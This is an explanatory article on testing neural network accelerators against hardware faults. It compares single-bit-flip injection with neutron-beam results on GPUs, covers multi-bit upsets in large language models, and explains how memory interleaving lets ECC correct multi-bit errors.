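# Testing neural network accelerators beyond single bit flips: multi-bit errors, permanent faults and particle-beam experiments

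## Background: particle strikes, chip faults and the single-bit-flip study

A neural network accelerator is a processor that does the arithmetic of neural networks at high speed. Graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known kind. Others include dedicated chips, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit, and circuits built on reprogrammable chips called field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs). Like any digital hardware, an accelerator occasionally produces a wrong bit because a particle of radiation disturbed it, it has a manufacturing defect, or it has worn out. In a self-driving car, a wrong bit may make the system miss a pedestrian.

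Engineers study such errors by fault injection, which means deliberately introducing a fault, in simulation or in a running device, and observing what follows. A fault model specifies which faults they inject, where, when and in what pattern. The standard fault model for neural networks flips one randomly chosen bit in one number. Most research on how well this represents real faults concerns radiation.

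### From a neutron to a wrong bit

Cosmic rays strike the upper atmosphere and set off showers of secondary particles. At ground level, the neutrons in these showers cause most of the errors in chips that are due to cosmic radiation. Rauch, in *Terrestrial Radiation Induced Soft Errors in Integrated Circuits*, gives the flux of neutrons above 10 MeV (million electronvolts) in New York as about 13 per square centimetre per hour.

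A neutron has no electric charge, so it leaves no trail in silicon unless it hits a nucleus. It may knock the nucleus out of place, but the hits that cause errors more often break the nucleus up, a process called spallation. In Rauch's example, a neutron hits silicon-28 and leaves two protons, two neutrons and an excited magnesium-25 nucleus, which then decays into a neutron, three helium nuclei and carbon-12. The charged fragments cause errors by freeing electrons as they slow down, which leaves behind mobile gaps called holes. Creating each electron-hole pair takes about 3.6 electronvolts, so a fragment that loses 1 MeV creates about 280,000 pairs, or about 44 femtocoulombs of charge.

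Much of this charge recombines. The charge that affects the circuit lies near a reverse-biased junction, the boundary inside a switched-off transistor where an electric field pulls electrons and holes apart. According to Texas Instruments' *Radiation Handbook for Electronics*, the field collects the nearest charge within a few nanoseconds, and more arrives by diffusion over hundreds of nanoseconds. The collected charge produces a brief pulse of current in the circuit.

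If the pulse lands in a memory cell and carries more than the cell's critical charge, the cell flips, which is called a single-event upset (SEU). Critical charge has fallen as cells have shrunk. *Proton and Neutron Induced SEU Cross Section Modeling and Simulation* (Zebrev, Samotaev and colleagues, 2024) puts it below one femtocoulomb for the most highly scaled memories, which corresponds to a few thousand electrons and a few thousand electronvolts. A fragment that loses 1 MeV in the right place therefore frees dozens of times the charge needed, and that charge can spread over several cells. When one particle upsets more than one cell, the event is a multi-cell upset (MCU). If two or more of the flipped bits are in the same data word, it is also a multi-bit upset (MBU).

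A single-event transient (SET) is a pulse in logic that doesn't store a value. It dies away unless a storage element captures it. Texas Instruments lists three conditions for capture: the pulse must be strong enough to travel through the gates, an open logical path must lead from the struck gate to a latch or memory element, and the pulse must arrive tall and wide enough at the moment when the latch samples its input. The chance of capture rises linearly with clock frequency, since a faster clock samples more often. Once a latch has captured the pulse, the error looks exactly like an upset of the latch itself. A large pulse on the clock wiring is worse, because it can make every element on that branch capture its input at the wrong time.

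Heavy ions, which are common in space, can upset a cell without a nuclear collision because they are charged and ionise the silicon all along their path. Fast protons behave much more like neutrons. According to ESA (2017), only about one in 100,000 causes a nuclear reaction, and most pass through with little effect. Zebrev and colleagues give typical peak measured sensitivities of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁴ square centimetres per bit for upsets by nuclear reaction, and 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for direct ionisation by heavy ions. The USPAS lecture slides *Subatomic Particles, Radiation Effects* give the rule of thumb that protons and neutrons above 50 MeV are equivalent. Unlike neutrons, however, protons below about 3 MeV can upset a cell by direct ionisation in chips with features of 45 nanometres or smaller.

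### What becomes of a wrong bit

Many wrong bits have no effect, and engineers call these faults masked. A program may overwrite a register before reading it, or the wrong bit may be in a part of an FPGA that the design does not use. Agiakatsikas, Foutris and colleagues (2023) describe both as ordinary cases in *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation*.

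Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, classify the remaining outcomes as most of the field does. In a detected unrecoverable error (DUE), the program crashes or hangs, or the hardware reports an error it cannot repair. A silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result with no error signal. For neural networks, they divide SDCs into tolerable ones, which change numbers in the last layer but not the decision, and critical ones, which change the class or the detected objects. Rech (2024), in *Radiation Experiments on AI accelerators*, gives the example of an object detector, where a slightly altered box around a person is tolerable, but failing to detect the person or reporting a nonexistent elephant with 99% confidence is critical.

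A single-event functional interrupt (SEFI) is a kind of DUE in which the device stops operating normally until someone restarts, resets or power-cycles it. The usual cause is an upset or a captured transient in control logic.

An error-correcting code (ECC) protects memory by storing extra bits, computed from the data, and checking them on every read. The usual kind, SECDED, corrects one wrong bit per word and detects two. A typical layout adds 8 check bits to 64 data bits. Two wrong bits produce an error report and possibly a DUE. Three or more may go undetected or cause the decoder to flip a correct bit. Designers therefore often interleave the cells, so that physical neighbours belong to different words and a multi-cell upset leaves at most one wrong bit in each. ECC protects only stored data. On the two GPUs that Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested, SECDED covers the register file,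 shared memory and caches, but not other units such as the schedulers.

### How long a fault lasts

The current pulse lasts well under a microsecond, but the wrong bit it leaves behind persists until something overwrites it. An error in a buffered intermediate result may last a fraction of a second. An error in a weight lasts until the system reloads the model, which may not happen for weeks in a service that runs continuously. Texas Instruments classifies all of these as soft errors because the data is wrong but the circuit is intact.

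A permanent fault is physical damage that survives a restart. The standard example is a wire stuck at 0 or 1. Manufacturing and wear cause such faults, and radiation does too, though less often. In a latch-up, for example, a particle turns on a parasitic transistor, and the resulting current can destroy the part. Particles also knock atoms out of the crystal lattice. This damage accumulates, but the transistors used in digital logic tolerate a good deal of it.

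Intermittent faults are harder to detect because the defect is lasting but causes errors only under some data, temperatures, voltages or clock speeds. A chip can pass a factory test and then fail on a particular job on a hot day. Reloading memory corrects soft errors but not permanent or intermittent faults, and an injection that lasts for a single operation cannot represent either of these faults.

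### How the hardware runs a network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs, called activations, by learned weights and adds up the products. In a fully connected layer this is already a matrix multiplication. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across an image, and software usually turns that into a matrix multiplication too, by copying each patch of the image into a row of a matrix. Nearly all the work then has one form:

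y_c = b_c + Σ_r a_r · w_rc

Here a_r is an activation, w_rc a weight, b_c a constant called the bias, and y_c one output. The three main kinds of hardware organise these sums differently, and a fault spreads differently in each.

A GPU divides the output matrix among thousands of threads. On NVIDIA's GPUs, the threads run in groups of 32, called warps, and a scheduler issues the same instruction to the whole group. Newer GPUs add tensor cores, units that multiply 4×4 matrices in one step. A flipped bit in one thread's register corrupts that thread's result, while an upset in the warp scheduler can corrupt all 32 results at once. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues describe the resulting errors in the output matrix as a single wrong element, a wrong row or a wrong block.

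A systolic array is a grid of multiply-and-add units through which data moves in step with the clock. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical one. Each unit holds an 8-bit weight. Activations, also 8 bits, enter on the left and move right, and 32-bit partial sums move down the columns into accumulators. A final stage shifts, rounds and clips each 32-bit total to 8 bits, which hides some errors. A wrong bit in a partial sum affects one total, while one in a held weight affects every product its unit computes until the next weight arrives.

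An FPGA's configuration memory defines its circuit by setting what each small lookup table computes and how the wires connect. A designer can use it to build a systolic array or something quite different. In most current devices, this memory consists of ordinary cells that a particle strike can upset. An upset there changes the circuit instead of the data, and the altered circuit keeps computing wrongly on each new input until something rewrites the bit.

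*Safe-NEureka* (2026), which presents an accelerator for satellites, warns that one fault in a scheduler or other shared unit can reach many processing elements or lock up the machine until it is reset. It adds that each bit of a newer chip is less vulnerable, but accelerators hold so many more bits that their total error rate still rises.

### Number formats and what one flip does

A flipped bit can have a negligible or severe effect, depending on how the hardware stores numbers. INT8 is an 8-bit signed integer from −128 to 127, which software multiplies by a fixed scale. The floating-point formats work like scientific notation in base two, with a sign bit, an exponent that sets the size, and a mantissa that holds the digits.

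Take 0.5 in FP32, the 32-bit format. It equals 1.0 × 2⁻¹, and the exponent field stores −1 plus an offset of 127, which is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flip the leading exponent bit and the field reads 11111110, or 254. The value is now 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flip the leading mantissa bit instead and 1.0 × 2⁻¹ becomes 1.5 × 2⁻¹, which is 0.75. The 16-bit formats divide their bits differently:

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | 0.5 after a flip of the leading exponent bit | 0.5 after a flip of the leading mantissa bit | 0.5 after a flip of the last mantissa bit |
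|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.75 | 0.50000006 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 32,768 | 0.75 | 0.5005 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.75 | 0.5039 |

BF16 keeps the wide exponent of FP32, so it has the same worst case. In INT8 with a scale of 1/64, 0.5 is stored as the integer 32. Flipping the largest magnitude bit gives 96, or 1.5, and flipping the sign bit gives −96, or −1.5. No single flip changes a stored INT8 value by more than 128 steps. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) states as a general rule that an exponent error multiplies the value while an integer error adds to it, which makes floating point the most fragile of the formats the paper compares.

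The effect of a flip also depends on the original value. Flipping the leading exponent bit of an FP32 number turns 0.5 into roughly 10³⁸, but it turns 2.0 into zero because that bit is already 1. A stray zero usually disrupts a network far less than a value as large as 10³⁸.

### Cross section and FIT

Two quantities connect a fault to a failure rate in the field. The cross section measures how sensitive a device is to a given kind of particle:

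cross section = events observed ÷ fluence

Fluence is the number of particles that each square centimetre received over the whole exposure, so the cross section comes out in square centimetres. It is the size of an imaginary target that produces one event each time a particle hits it. Flux is the same count per unit of time. Multiplying the cross section by the flux of the place where the device will work gives a rate, which engineers quote in FIT, the expected failures in one billion hours:

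FIT = cross section × flux × 10⁹ hours

A device with a cross section of 10⁻⁹ cm², exposed to 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, has a failure rate of 13 FIT. One such device would fail about once every 8,800 years on average, while a fleet of 100,000 would have a failure roughly every 32 days. Agiakatsikas and colleagues cite a flux about 500 times higher at 40,000 feet and high latitudes, which would raise the single device's rate to 6,500 FIT.

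Every reported cross section needs a definition of the events it counts. Agiakatsikas and colleagues distinguish a static cross section, which counts upsets such as flipped memory bits, from a dynamic one, which counts only the errors that reach an application's output. Papers also differ in whether they give the figure per bit or per device. For the configuration memory of one AMD chip, Agiakatsikas and colleagues quote the maker's value of 2.67 × 10⁻¹⁶ cm² per bit. A hundred million such bits would have a cross section of 2.67 × 10⁻⁸ cm² and an upset rate of about 350 FIT. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues call errors divided by fluence a FIT rate, but that ratio is the cross section and still has to be multiplied by a flux to give a rate.

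At natural flux, events are too rare to count enough of them in a practical time. Facilities such as ChipIr in Britain therefore offer neutron beams that resemble the terrestrial environment at up to a billion times its intensity (Oliver, 2024, *Improving AI reliability for space and safety-critical applications*).

### The single-bit-flip study

Beam time is scarce, and a beam does not show where in the chip an error began. Most researchers therefore work in software. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, follow the usual procedure:

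1. Run the trained network on a test input with no fault and keep the output, known as the golden run.
2. Choose a layer, a weight or activation within it, and a bit position.
3. Flip that bit.
4. Run the network with the altered value.
5. Compare the two outputs and record whether the top-ranked class has changed.
6. Repeat many times. The share of runs in which the class changed is the estimated failure rate.

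Researchers corrupt weights and activations in slightly different ways. A weight does not depend on the input, so a researcher can corrupt it once and run many test images through the damaged network. An activation is computed anew for each image.

Testing every possible bit flip soon becomes impractical. Bires and colleagues calculate that an exhaustive test of the activations in ResNet8, a small image classifier, would take 9.4 million injections. An established sampling method needs 740,354, which took a little over seven hours on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Their own method needs 34,934 and took 28 minutes, with the same target error margin of one point at 99% confidence. It needs fewer injections because it uses the fact that a flip's effect depends on the original value. When they flipped bit 30 of FP32 activations, the leading exponent bit, accuracy dropped sharply for some ranges of values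 and hardly changed for others. They group values for which flips have similar effects, make most injections in the groups that are common or hard to predict, and weight the results by how often each group occurs.

Fault injection gives a propagation probability, the share of injected faults that reach the output as a given kind of error. Because every run begins with a fault already in place, an engineer must multiply this probability by the rate at which such faults occur to get a failure rate in time. If a memory has an upset rate of 13 FIT and 2% of the upsets change the network's decision, the critical SDC rate is 0.26 FIT.

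The narrow error margin also applies only to the population of faults that the researcher sampled. Bires and colleagues say that they do not assess whether single flips are realistic, and that real faults may affect several bits or be correlated in space and time. The procedure rests on four assumptions.

The first concerns where faults occur. Software injection puts them in weights and activations, which the framework exposes, and usually gives every bit of a given kind the same chance of being flipped. It cannot reach schedulers, clock wiring or configuration memory, which do not appear in the software. This omission matters, because Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found 8.66 times as many misdetections in beam tests of one object detector as with single-bit injection.

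Each run also flips only one bit in one word. This is a reasonable first approximation for memory, where single-bit upsets still dominate, though *UniCASE* (2026) notes that upsets of adjacent cells become more likely as technology shrinks. The approximation is much weaker for logic, because a wrong multiplication can differ from the right answer in any number of bits.

The procedure also implicitly sets how long each error lasts. A flipped activation lasts for one inference, and a flipped weight lasts for the whole test set. A stuck wire in a multiplier behaves differently from both, because it corrupts different numbers in every layer, and only when the wire's correct value differs from the stuck one.

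Finally, the study injects flips as though the memory had no ECC, so every flip reaches the network. On hardware with SECDED, the code corrects a single wrong bit in a protected word. The errors that still get through come from multi-bit upsets and unprotected logic, and the study injects neither kind.

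## Judging what a single-bit-flip study leaves out

A particle beam strikes the whole chip, including the schedulers and other logic that injection software cannot reach, so it can show how much a single-bit study misses. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues ran several neural networks on GPUs in neutron beams. They then used software to inject four kinds of fault into one of those networks, to see which kinds reproduced the damage.

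### Neutron tests of two GPUs

They tested two NVIDIA GPUs, the 28-nanometre Tesla K40 and the newer 12-nanometre Tesla V100. The K40 ran an image classifier, ResNet, and two object detectors, YOLOv1 and Faster R-CNN. The V100 ran a later detector, YOLOv3, in both FP16 and FP32. The beams, at ChipIr and at LANSCE in the United States, delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second. Even at that flux, fewer than one run in 1,000 ended in an error, so it is very unlikely that two particles contributed to the same error.

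The two-centimetre-wide beam missed the K40's main memory, so the team could compare results with ECC on and off. The V100's main memory is too close to the processor for the beam to miss it, so they tested that board only with ECC on.

Crashes and hangs (DUEs) outnumbered silent data corruptions (SDCs) in every configuration. Faster R-CNN and ResNet had more than ten times YOLO's SDC rate and up to five times its DUE rate. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues attribute the extra DUEs to these two networks' many synchronisations between the GPU and its host computer, during which a fault can easily stop the program.

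They also tested matrix multiplication on its own, because it accounts for 70% to 86% of the operations in these networks. They chose matrices large enough to use the whole chip and recorded which elements of the output were wrong.

### How one strike produces many wrong outputs

Each element of an output matrix C = AB is a sum of products:

c_ij = Σ_k a_ik · b_kj

The damage depends on how many of these sums use the corrupted part of the chip. If a bit flips in the register that holds the running total for c_ij, only that element is wrong. If it flips in a cached copy of a_ik, the error enters every sum in row i that reads the copy. Similarly, an error in a cached copy of b_kj enters every sum in column j that reads it.

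A fault in control logic can corrupt more of the output. To save time, GPU software splits the matrices into tiles and gives each tile to one streaming multiprocessor, a group of cores with its own schedulers and cache. If a fault sends a thread to the wrong multiprocessor, or makes some threads miss a synchronisation, the whole part of the output computed from that tile may be wrong.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues sorted the errors into four patterns: single elements, lines along a row or column, squares (four or more wrong elements in a rectangle) and random scatter. Most of the strikes that corrupted the output damaged more than one element.

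They think square error patterns may be the most severe for neural networks. In a convolutional layer, each row of the output matrix corresponds to a position in the image and each column to a filter, so a square corrupts several features at several positions. The next layer may then receive many wrong values at once.

The number format and the arithmetic units also affected the results. Without tensor cores, FP32 multiplication had about twice the SDC rate of FP16, which the team attributes to FP32 using twice the hardware. Tensor cores slightly lowered the SDC rate in FP16 but raised it by about 20% in FP32, where the V100 has to convert the numbers to FP16 first. Tensor cores also produced more single-element errors than ordinary instructions, but more DUEs as well.

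### Why ECC removes mostly harmless errors

On the K40, 8% of YOLOv1's SDCs were critical with ECC off and 61% with ECC on. For Faster R-CNN, the share rose from 5% to 25%. The critical share can rise because there are fewer non-critical SDCs, so these figures alone don't show that ECC made the networks less safe.

The total did shrink, though the two published accounts disagree about how much. An earlier conference paper on the same tests, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Deep Neural Networks Neutrons-Induced Error Model*, gives the SDC rates with ECC on as 21%, 13.6% and 22% of the rates with ECC off, for YOLOv1, Faster R-CNN and ResNet. The later paper has the same numbers but says that the rates were 21%, 13.6% and 22% "less". The earlier wording is far more plausible, because the later paper also says that ECC can cut the error rate by an order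 of magnitude. If we accept it and set each network's SDC rate without ECC to 100, the rates work out as follows:

| Network | ECC | All SDCs | Critical share | Critical SDCs | Tolerable SDCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | off | 100 | 8% | 8 | 92 |
| YOLOv1 | on | 21 | 61% | 13 | 8 |
| Faster R-CNN | off | 100 | 5% | 5 | 95 |
| Faster R-CNN | on | 13.6 | 25% | 3.4 | 10 |

ECC removed about 90% of the tolerable errors and had no consistent effect on the critical ones. The apparent rise for YOLOv1, from 8 to 13, may well be noise, since ECC has no obvious way to create silent errors. If the later paper's wording were correct, ECC would have multiplied YOLOv1's critical errors by six, which is hard to believe.

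The error patterns explain the difference. ECC corrects flips in registers and caches, which produce mostly single errors and lines, both of which networks tend to tolerate. It doesn't correct faults in schedulers and arithmetic units, so squares make up a larger share of the remaining errors. ECC also stops the program at a double-bit error, which raised DUE rates by up to 30% for the three networks on the K40.

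A study that flips single bits in stored data therefore misses the source of most critical errors on a GPU with ECC.

### Four kinds of injected fault

For the software half of the comparison, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues modified NVBitFI, an NVIDIA tool that alters the results of machine instructions while a program runs on a real GPU. They flipped single bits, replaced whole results with random bits in either one thread or all 32 threads of a warp, and set results to zero throughout a warp. They based the warp-wide faults on earlier simulations of a GPU's circuits, in which faults in shared units affected a whole warp. They reproduced these effects in software because simulating a single configuration of matrix multiplication at the circuit level would take about 480,000 hours.

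They first made 644 injections of each kind into each version of matrix multiplication on the V100. A single bit flip always produced exactly one wrong element, presumably because the altered result was the running total for that element. Warp-wide faults produced squares in 99% of cases in FP16 and 95% in FP32. With tensor cores, these figures fell to 95% and 69%, which the team attributes partly to the way tensor cores round. Only the warp-wide faults reliably reproduced the squares that the beam had caused.

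Next came YOLOv3, with 2,000 injections of each kind in each number format. The percentages below appear to be shares of all injected faults:

| Injected fault | What it changes | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bit flip | one bit of one result | 9.3% | 2.9% |
| Random value | one whole result | 26.9% | 39.0% |
| Warp-wide zero | results in 32 threads, set to zero | 13.7% | 4.0% |
| Warp-wide random value | results in 32 threads, set to random bits | 45.7% | 50.1% |

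The figures for random values include only critical SDCs, while those for bit flips and zeros include all SDCs, so the table may understate the gap between random values and the other two.

When the team pooled all four kinds, critical SDCs were 3.53 times as common as with single flips in FP16, and 8.66 times as common in FP32. Both ratios compare one set of injections with another, but the paper's abstract presents the 8.66 as a gap between single flips and the beam, because the pooled result came close to the beam's. In the beam, 21% of YOLOv3's SDCs were critical in FP16 and 27% in FP32, compared with about a quarter in both formats in the pooled injections.

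### How much the match with the beam proves

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the two percentages seem to measure different things and could agree by coincidence. The beam figure is the share of SDCs that were critical. The injection figure appears to be the share of all injected faults that led to a critical SDC, so its denominator also includes faults that had no effect.

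The choice of images also makes a high injection figure more likely. The team injected faults only into frames that had already produced critical SDCs in the beam, because using every frame from the beam tests would have taken too long. These frames may be unusually easy to disturb, for example because the network only just detects a pedestrian in them. This probably affects the ratios of 3.53 and 8.66 less than it affects the match with the beam, since the team used the same frames for single flips and the other faults.

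The ratios depend much more on the mix of faults. The pool has 2,000 injections of each of the four kinds, which gives them equal weight, but no measurement shows that they occur equally often in a real chip. The average of the four FP32 figures is 24.0%, or 8.3 times the figure for single flips. If nine faults in ten were single flips and the other three kinds split the rest equally, the average would fall to 5.7%, about twice the single-flip figure. On a chip with ECC, single flips could instead be rarer than in the pool, because the hardware corrects most of those that occur in memory.

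Even a fault model that correctly reproduces the proportion of critical errors can be wrong by a factor of ten about how many occur per year. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues also point out that their injector can introduce faults only into hardware that a program can access, which excludes parts such as memory buffers. The match also covers only one network on one GPU.

The evidence from matrix multiplication is stronger because it doesn't depend on an assumption about the mix. In the beam experiments, most errors covered several elements. Single-bit injection never produced such an error, so it cannot be a complete model of the faults in these chips.

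How much the omitted errors harm a network depends on what the wrong values are as well as how many there are. Setting 32 results to zero in FP32 did little more harm than flipping a single bit. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues compare this to regularisation, a family of training methods, some of which deliberately set parts of a network to zero. Replacing one result with random bits raised the figure from 2.9% to 39.0%, and extending the random values to the whole warp added only another 11 points. Most of the gap between single flips and the harsher models in FP32 therefore comes from the size of the error rather than the number of wrong results, while in FP16 the two matter about equally.

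The number format accounts for much of this. A random flip in a 32-bit number has a one in 32 chance, or 3.1%, of hitting the leading exponent bit. That is close to the 2.9% of single flips that caused an SDC, so flips in that bit may explain most of them. A random 32-bit pattern is far more dangerous because half of all such patterns represent numbers of magnitude 2 or more, and over a third represent magnitudes above a billion. Uniformly random bits are therefore a severe assumption, and a faulty multiplier may well give answers that are wrong by much less.

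### When one bit was enough

Research on ordinary programs gives a more favourable picture of the single-bit model. In the largest of these studies, *One Bit is (Not) Enough*, Sangchoolie, Pattabiraman and Karlsson made about 27 million injections into 15 programs, including sorting, image processing, checksums and route finding. In each run they flipped either one bit or up to 30, in the same register or in registers used up to 1,000 instructions apart. They asked whether single flips are "pessimistic", meaning that they cause at least as large a share of SDCs as multiple flips do. If so, testing only single flips errs on the safe side.

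In 92% of the test campaigns, single flips gave a pessimistic estimate of the SDC share compared with multiple flips. In the rest, two or three flips were nearly always enough to reach the highest SDC share. Sangchoolie and colleagues review three earlier studies that compared single and double flips and found only marginal differences on average.

Flipping more bits often causes more crashes and fewer silent data corruptions (SDCs). Many registers hold memory addresses, and a corrupted address usually makes the program stop with an error. Each additional flip is another chance to hit an address, and a run that crashes cannot end in an SDC.

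The exceptions fit this explanation. When Sangchoolie and colleagues corrupted registers just before an instruction read them, single flips were pessimistic, or within one percentage point of being so, for 13 of the 15 programs. When they corrupted results just after an instruction wrote them, which hits more data and fewer addresses, single flips fell short for about half the programs. The largest shortfall was 17 percentage points, in a program of basic mathematical calculations. Single flips injected this way also triggered the fewest crashes and other detections in that program.

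The usual neural network study is more like that program than like the others. It corrupts only data (weights and activations), so extra errors cannot end the run by hitting an address. Sangchoolie and colleagues also counted any difference in the output as an SDC, however small, whereas a neural network has a critical SDC only if the error is large enough to change its decision. A second or third flip can make the error that large.

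Their study also does not cover warp-wide faults. Its flips were independent and hit one register at a time, while a faulty warp scheduler corrupts 32 related results at once. The finding that a few more random flips seldom increase silent errors in ordinary programs therefore does not really conflict with the finding that faults in a GPU's shared logic do not look like random flips.

### Large language models

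Experiments on large language models have so far tested more than one flip at a time, but not the error patterns that faults in shared logic produce. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected faults into three open models with between 3.8 and 8.5 billion parameters, on 13 tasks ranging from multiple-choice questions to writing code. Most trials used one flip, in an activation or a weight. For one model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, they also flipped two random bits in the same 16-bit weight while the model was reading the prompt. Average accuracy was 63.97% with one flip and 61.92% with two.

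The model's accuracy without faults averages 65.5% over the 13 tasks. One flip lowered it by about 1.6 points and two lowered it by 3.6, more than twice as much, though Huang and colleagues describe accuracy with two flips as slightly lower than with one. In FP16, flips of the leading exponent bit did by far the most damage. On one question-answering task they cut accuracy from 84% to 63%, while flips of any other bit left it above 80%. Two random flips are twice as likely as one to hit that bit, which alone would explain a doubling of the loss. Huang and colleagues did not test flips that span several words.

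A second study, *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), injected bit flips at the level of machine instructions, using NVBitFI on an A100 GPU with six models of up to 3.2 billion parameters. With one flip per run, 21.7% of runs crashed, hung or gave a wrong output, compared with 85.6% with eight flips per run.

That steep rise is what we would expect from the single-flip failure rate. If each flip independently has a 21.7% chance of causing a failure, the chance that at least one of eight does so is 1 − 0.783⁸, or 85.9%. The eight-flip runs therefore add little to the one-flip results. They represent an accumulation of separate faults, whereas a single strike in shared logic produces similar errors at the same time.

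Chai and colleagues do expose a different gap in the usual method: their results suggest that a framework-level study of a language model misses the most common kind of failure, even when the fault is a single flipped bit. Most of the failures they saw were DUEs. Bad addresses, out-of-range registers and illegal operands caused more than 90% of those. As they added more flips, DUEs rose quickly and SDCs much more slowly, probably for the same reason as in ordinary programs. A tool that changes weights and activations inside PyTorch, a common software framework for neural networks, cannot produce these crashes because it never touches an address.

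The silent errors, however, were much what one would expect from a framework-level study. Of 200 traced errors, 89% came from wrong numbers and 11% from wrong addresses. In one case, a flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. Flipping the leading exponent bit of a 32-bit number caused silent errors in about 24% of runs on the GPT2 and Llama 3.2 models, compared with less than 1% for the low-order bits.

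Some studies set a bit error rate instead of a number of flips. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped random bits throughout the weights of language models at rates from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴. At low rates the models mostly wrote fluent text with faulty reasoning. In code-writing tests at rates above 10⁻⁹, every corrupted output was a string of malformed tokens.

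Even a rate of 10⁻⁹ means about 112 wrong bits at once in a model with seven billion 16-bit weights, which contain 112 billion bits. If each bit were as sensitive as the AMD configuration memory described earlier, neutrons at sea level would take about 33 years to cause that many upsets. The experiment is therefore a reasonable model of memory run at too low a voltage, or of errors that accumulate in strong radiation, but not of a single particle strike.

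How a study measures failure can matter as much as which faults it injects. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Models* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's accuracy can hold up under random bit flips while the quality of its text clearly deteriorates. A study that records only whether the final answer is right will miss that damage, whatever fault model it uses.

Huang and colleagues, Chai and colleagues, and Wen and colleagues did not inject warp-wide faults or compare their results with beam experiments. Their experiments therefore don't show whether the large gap found for YOLOv3 also exists for language models.

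### When a single-bit model is enough

Rech, a co-author of the beam study, takes a middle position. In his view, bit flips injected in software can work well for errors in memory, though not for predicting how often they happen, and are less accurate for faults in logic. Together with the other evidence, this suggests that a single-bit study is adequate if it meets all of these conditions:

- It concerns temporary errors in stored data, such as weights in a buffer. Single flips cannot stand in for faults in schedulers or other control logic, and are a poor guide to faults in arithmetic units.
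- The memory has no ECC. If it has, the study should concentrate on the faults that ECC lets through.
- One strike rarely upsets several neighbouring cells in that memory.
- The question is about wrong answers. To study crashes, the researcher needs a tool that can also corrupt addresses and instructions.
- The aim is to compare designs, layers or number formats, or to estimate a propagation probability, not to predict failures per year.
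- The sample includes enough flips of the leading exponent bits, and the results are broken down by bit position. A handful of positions can cause nearly all the critical errors, and an average over all bits hides them.
- The conclusion survives a harsher test. The researcher can repeat part of the study with whole values replaced by random bits and, on a GPU, with warp-wide faults. With 2,000 injections of each kind, the margin of error is at most about 2.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. If layer A still looks more fragile than layer B, single flips were good enough for that comparison.

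## Modelling errors that hit several memory bits at once

The bits that fail together in a real chip are usually close to each other, so flipping several stored bits at random is a poor way to simulate multi-bit errors.

### Accumulated upsets and single strikes

Researchers use "multi-bit" for three situations: a multi-cell upset (MCU), a multi-bit upset (MBU) within one word, and accumulated upsets, in which separate particles flip unrelated bits over a long period. Some papers reserve MCU for upsets spread over different words, and others call every cluster an MBU, so it helps to check a paper's definition before using its figures.

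At ground level, accumulated upsets rarely defeat ECC. If k random upsets fall in a memory of N words, the chance that at least two share a word is about

1 − exp(−k² ÷ 2N)

An 8 MB memory has about 1.05 million 64-bit words, so it takes about 1,200 upsets to reach an even chance that two land in the same word. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chipmaker AMD, assumes 1,000 FIT per megabit, or one upset every 1.8 years in a memory of this size. At that rate, 1,200 upsets would take more than 2,000 years. Many systems also scrub their memory, regularly reading it, correcting it and writing it back, so the upsets never accumulate. However, a single MCU can put two wrong bits in the same word.

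### How cell layout decides what ECC can correct

An MCU becomes an MBU when two or more of the upset cells belong to the same word. If a particle upsets three neighbouring cells in a row of memory, and all three belong to one word protected by SECDED, that word has a three-bit error.

SECDED gives each of the word's 72 bits (64 data bits and 8 check bits) its own pattern of eight binary digits. On a read, the decoder computes the syndrome, which is the exclusive-or of the patterns of all the wrong bits. If only one bit is wrong, the syndrome is that bit's pattern, and the decoder flips the bit back. In the common version, devised by Hsiao, every bit's pattern has an odd number of 1s. Two wrong bits produce a syndrome with an even number of 1s, which matches no bit's pattern, so the decoder reports an error. Three wrong bits produce an odd number of 1s again, so their syndrome can be the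 same as that of a single wrong bit.

For example, three wrong bits might have the patterns 00000111, 00001011 and 00010110. Their exclusive-or is 00011010, which is the pattern of a fourth bit. The decoder flips that bit, which was correct, so the word now has four wrong bits. The hardware logs this as a successful correction.

About 55% of random triple errors lead to a false correction, and the rest to an error report. The code assigns 72 of the 128 eight-digit patterns with an odd number of 1s to its bits. The syndrome of a triple error is also one of these 128 patterns, but it cannot equal the pattern of any of the three wrong bits. That leaves 125 possible syndromes, and the 69 that are assigned to other bits cause false corrections. For three neighbouring bits, the result depends on the order in which the designer assigned the patterns.

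Interleaving avoids the problem by alternating the cells of several words, here called A, B, C and D:

| Order of cells in the row | Wrong bits after three neighbouring upsets | Result with SECDED |
|---|---|---|
| A A A A A A | three in one word | false correction or error report |
| A B A B A B | two in one word, one in another | one word corrected, the other reported |
| A B C D A B | one in each of three words | all corrected |

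When D words are interleaved, a run of n upset cells leaves at most n/D (rounded up) wrong bits in any word. SECDED corrects one wrong bit per word, so it can correct every run of up to D cells.

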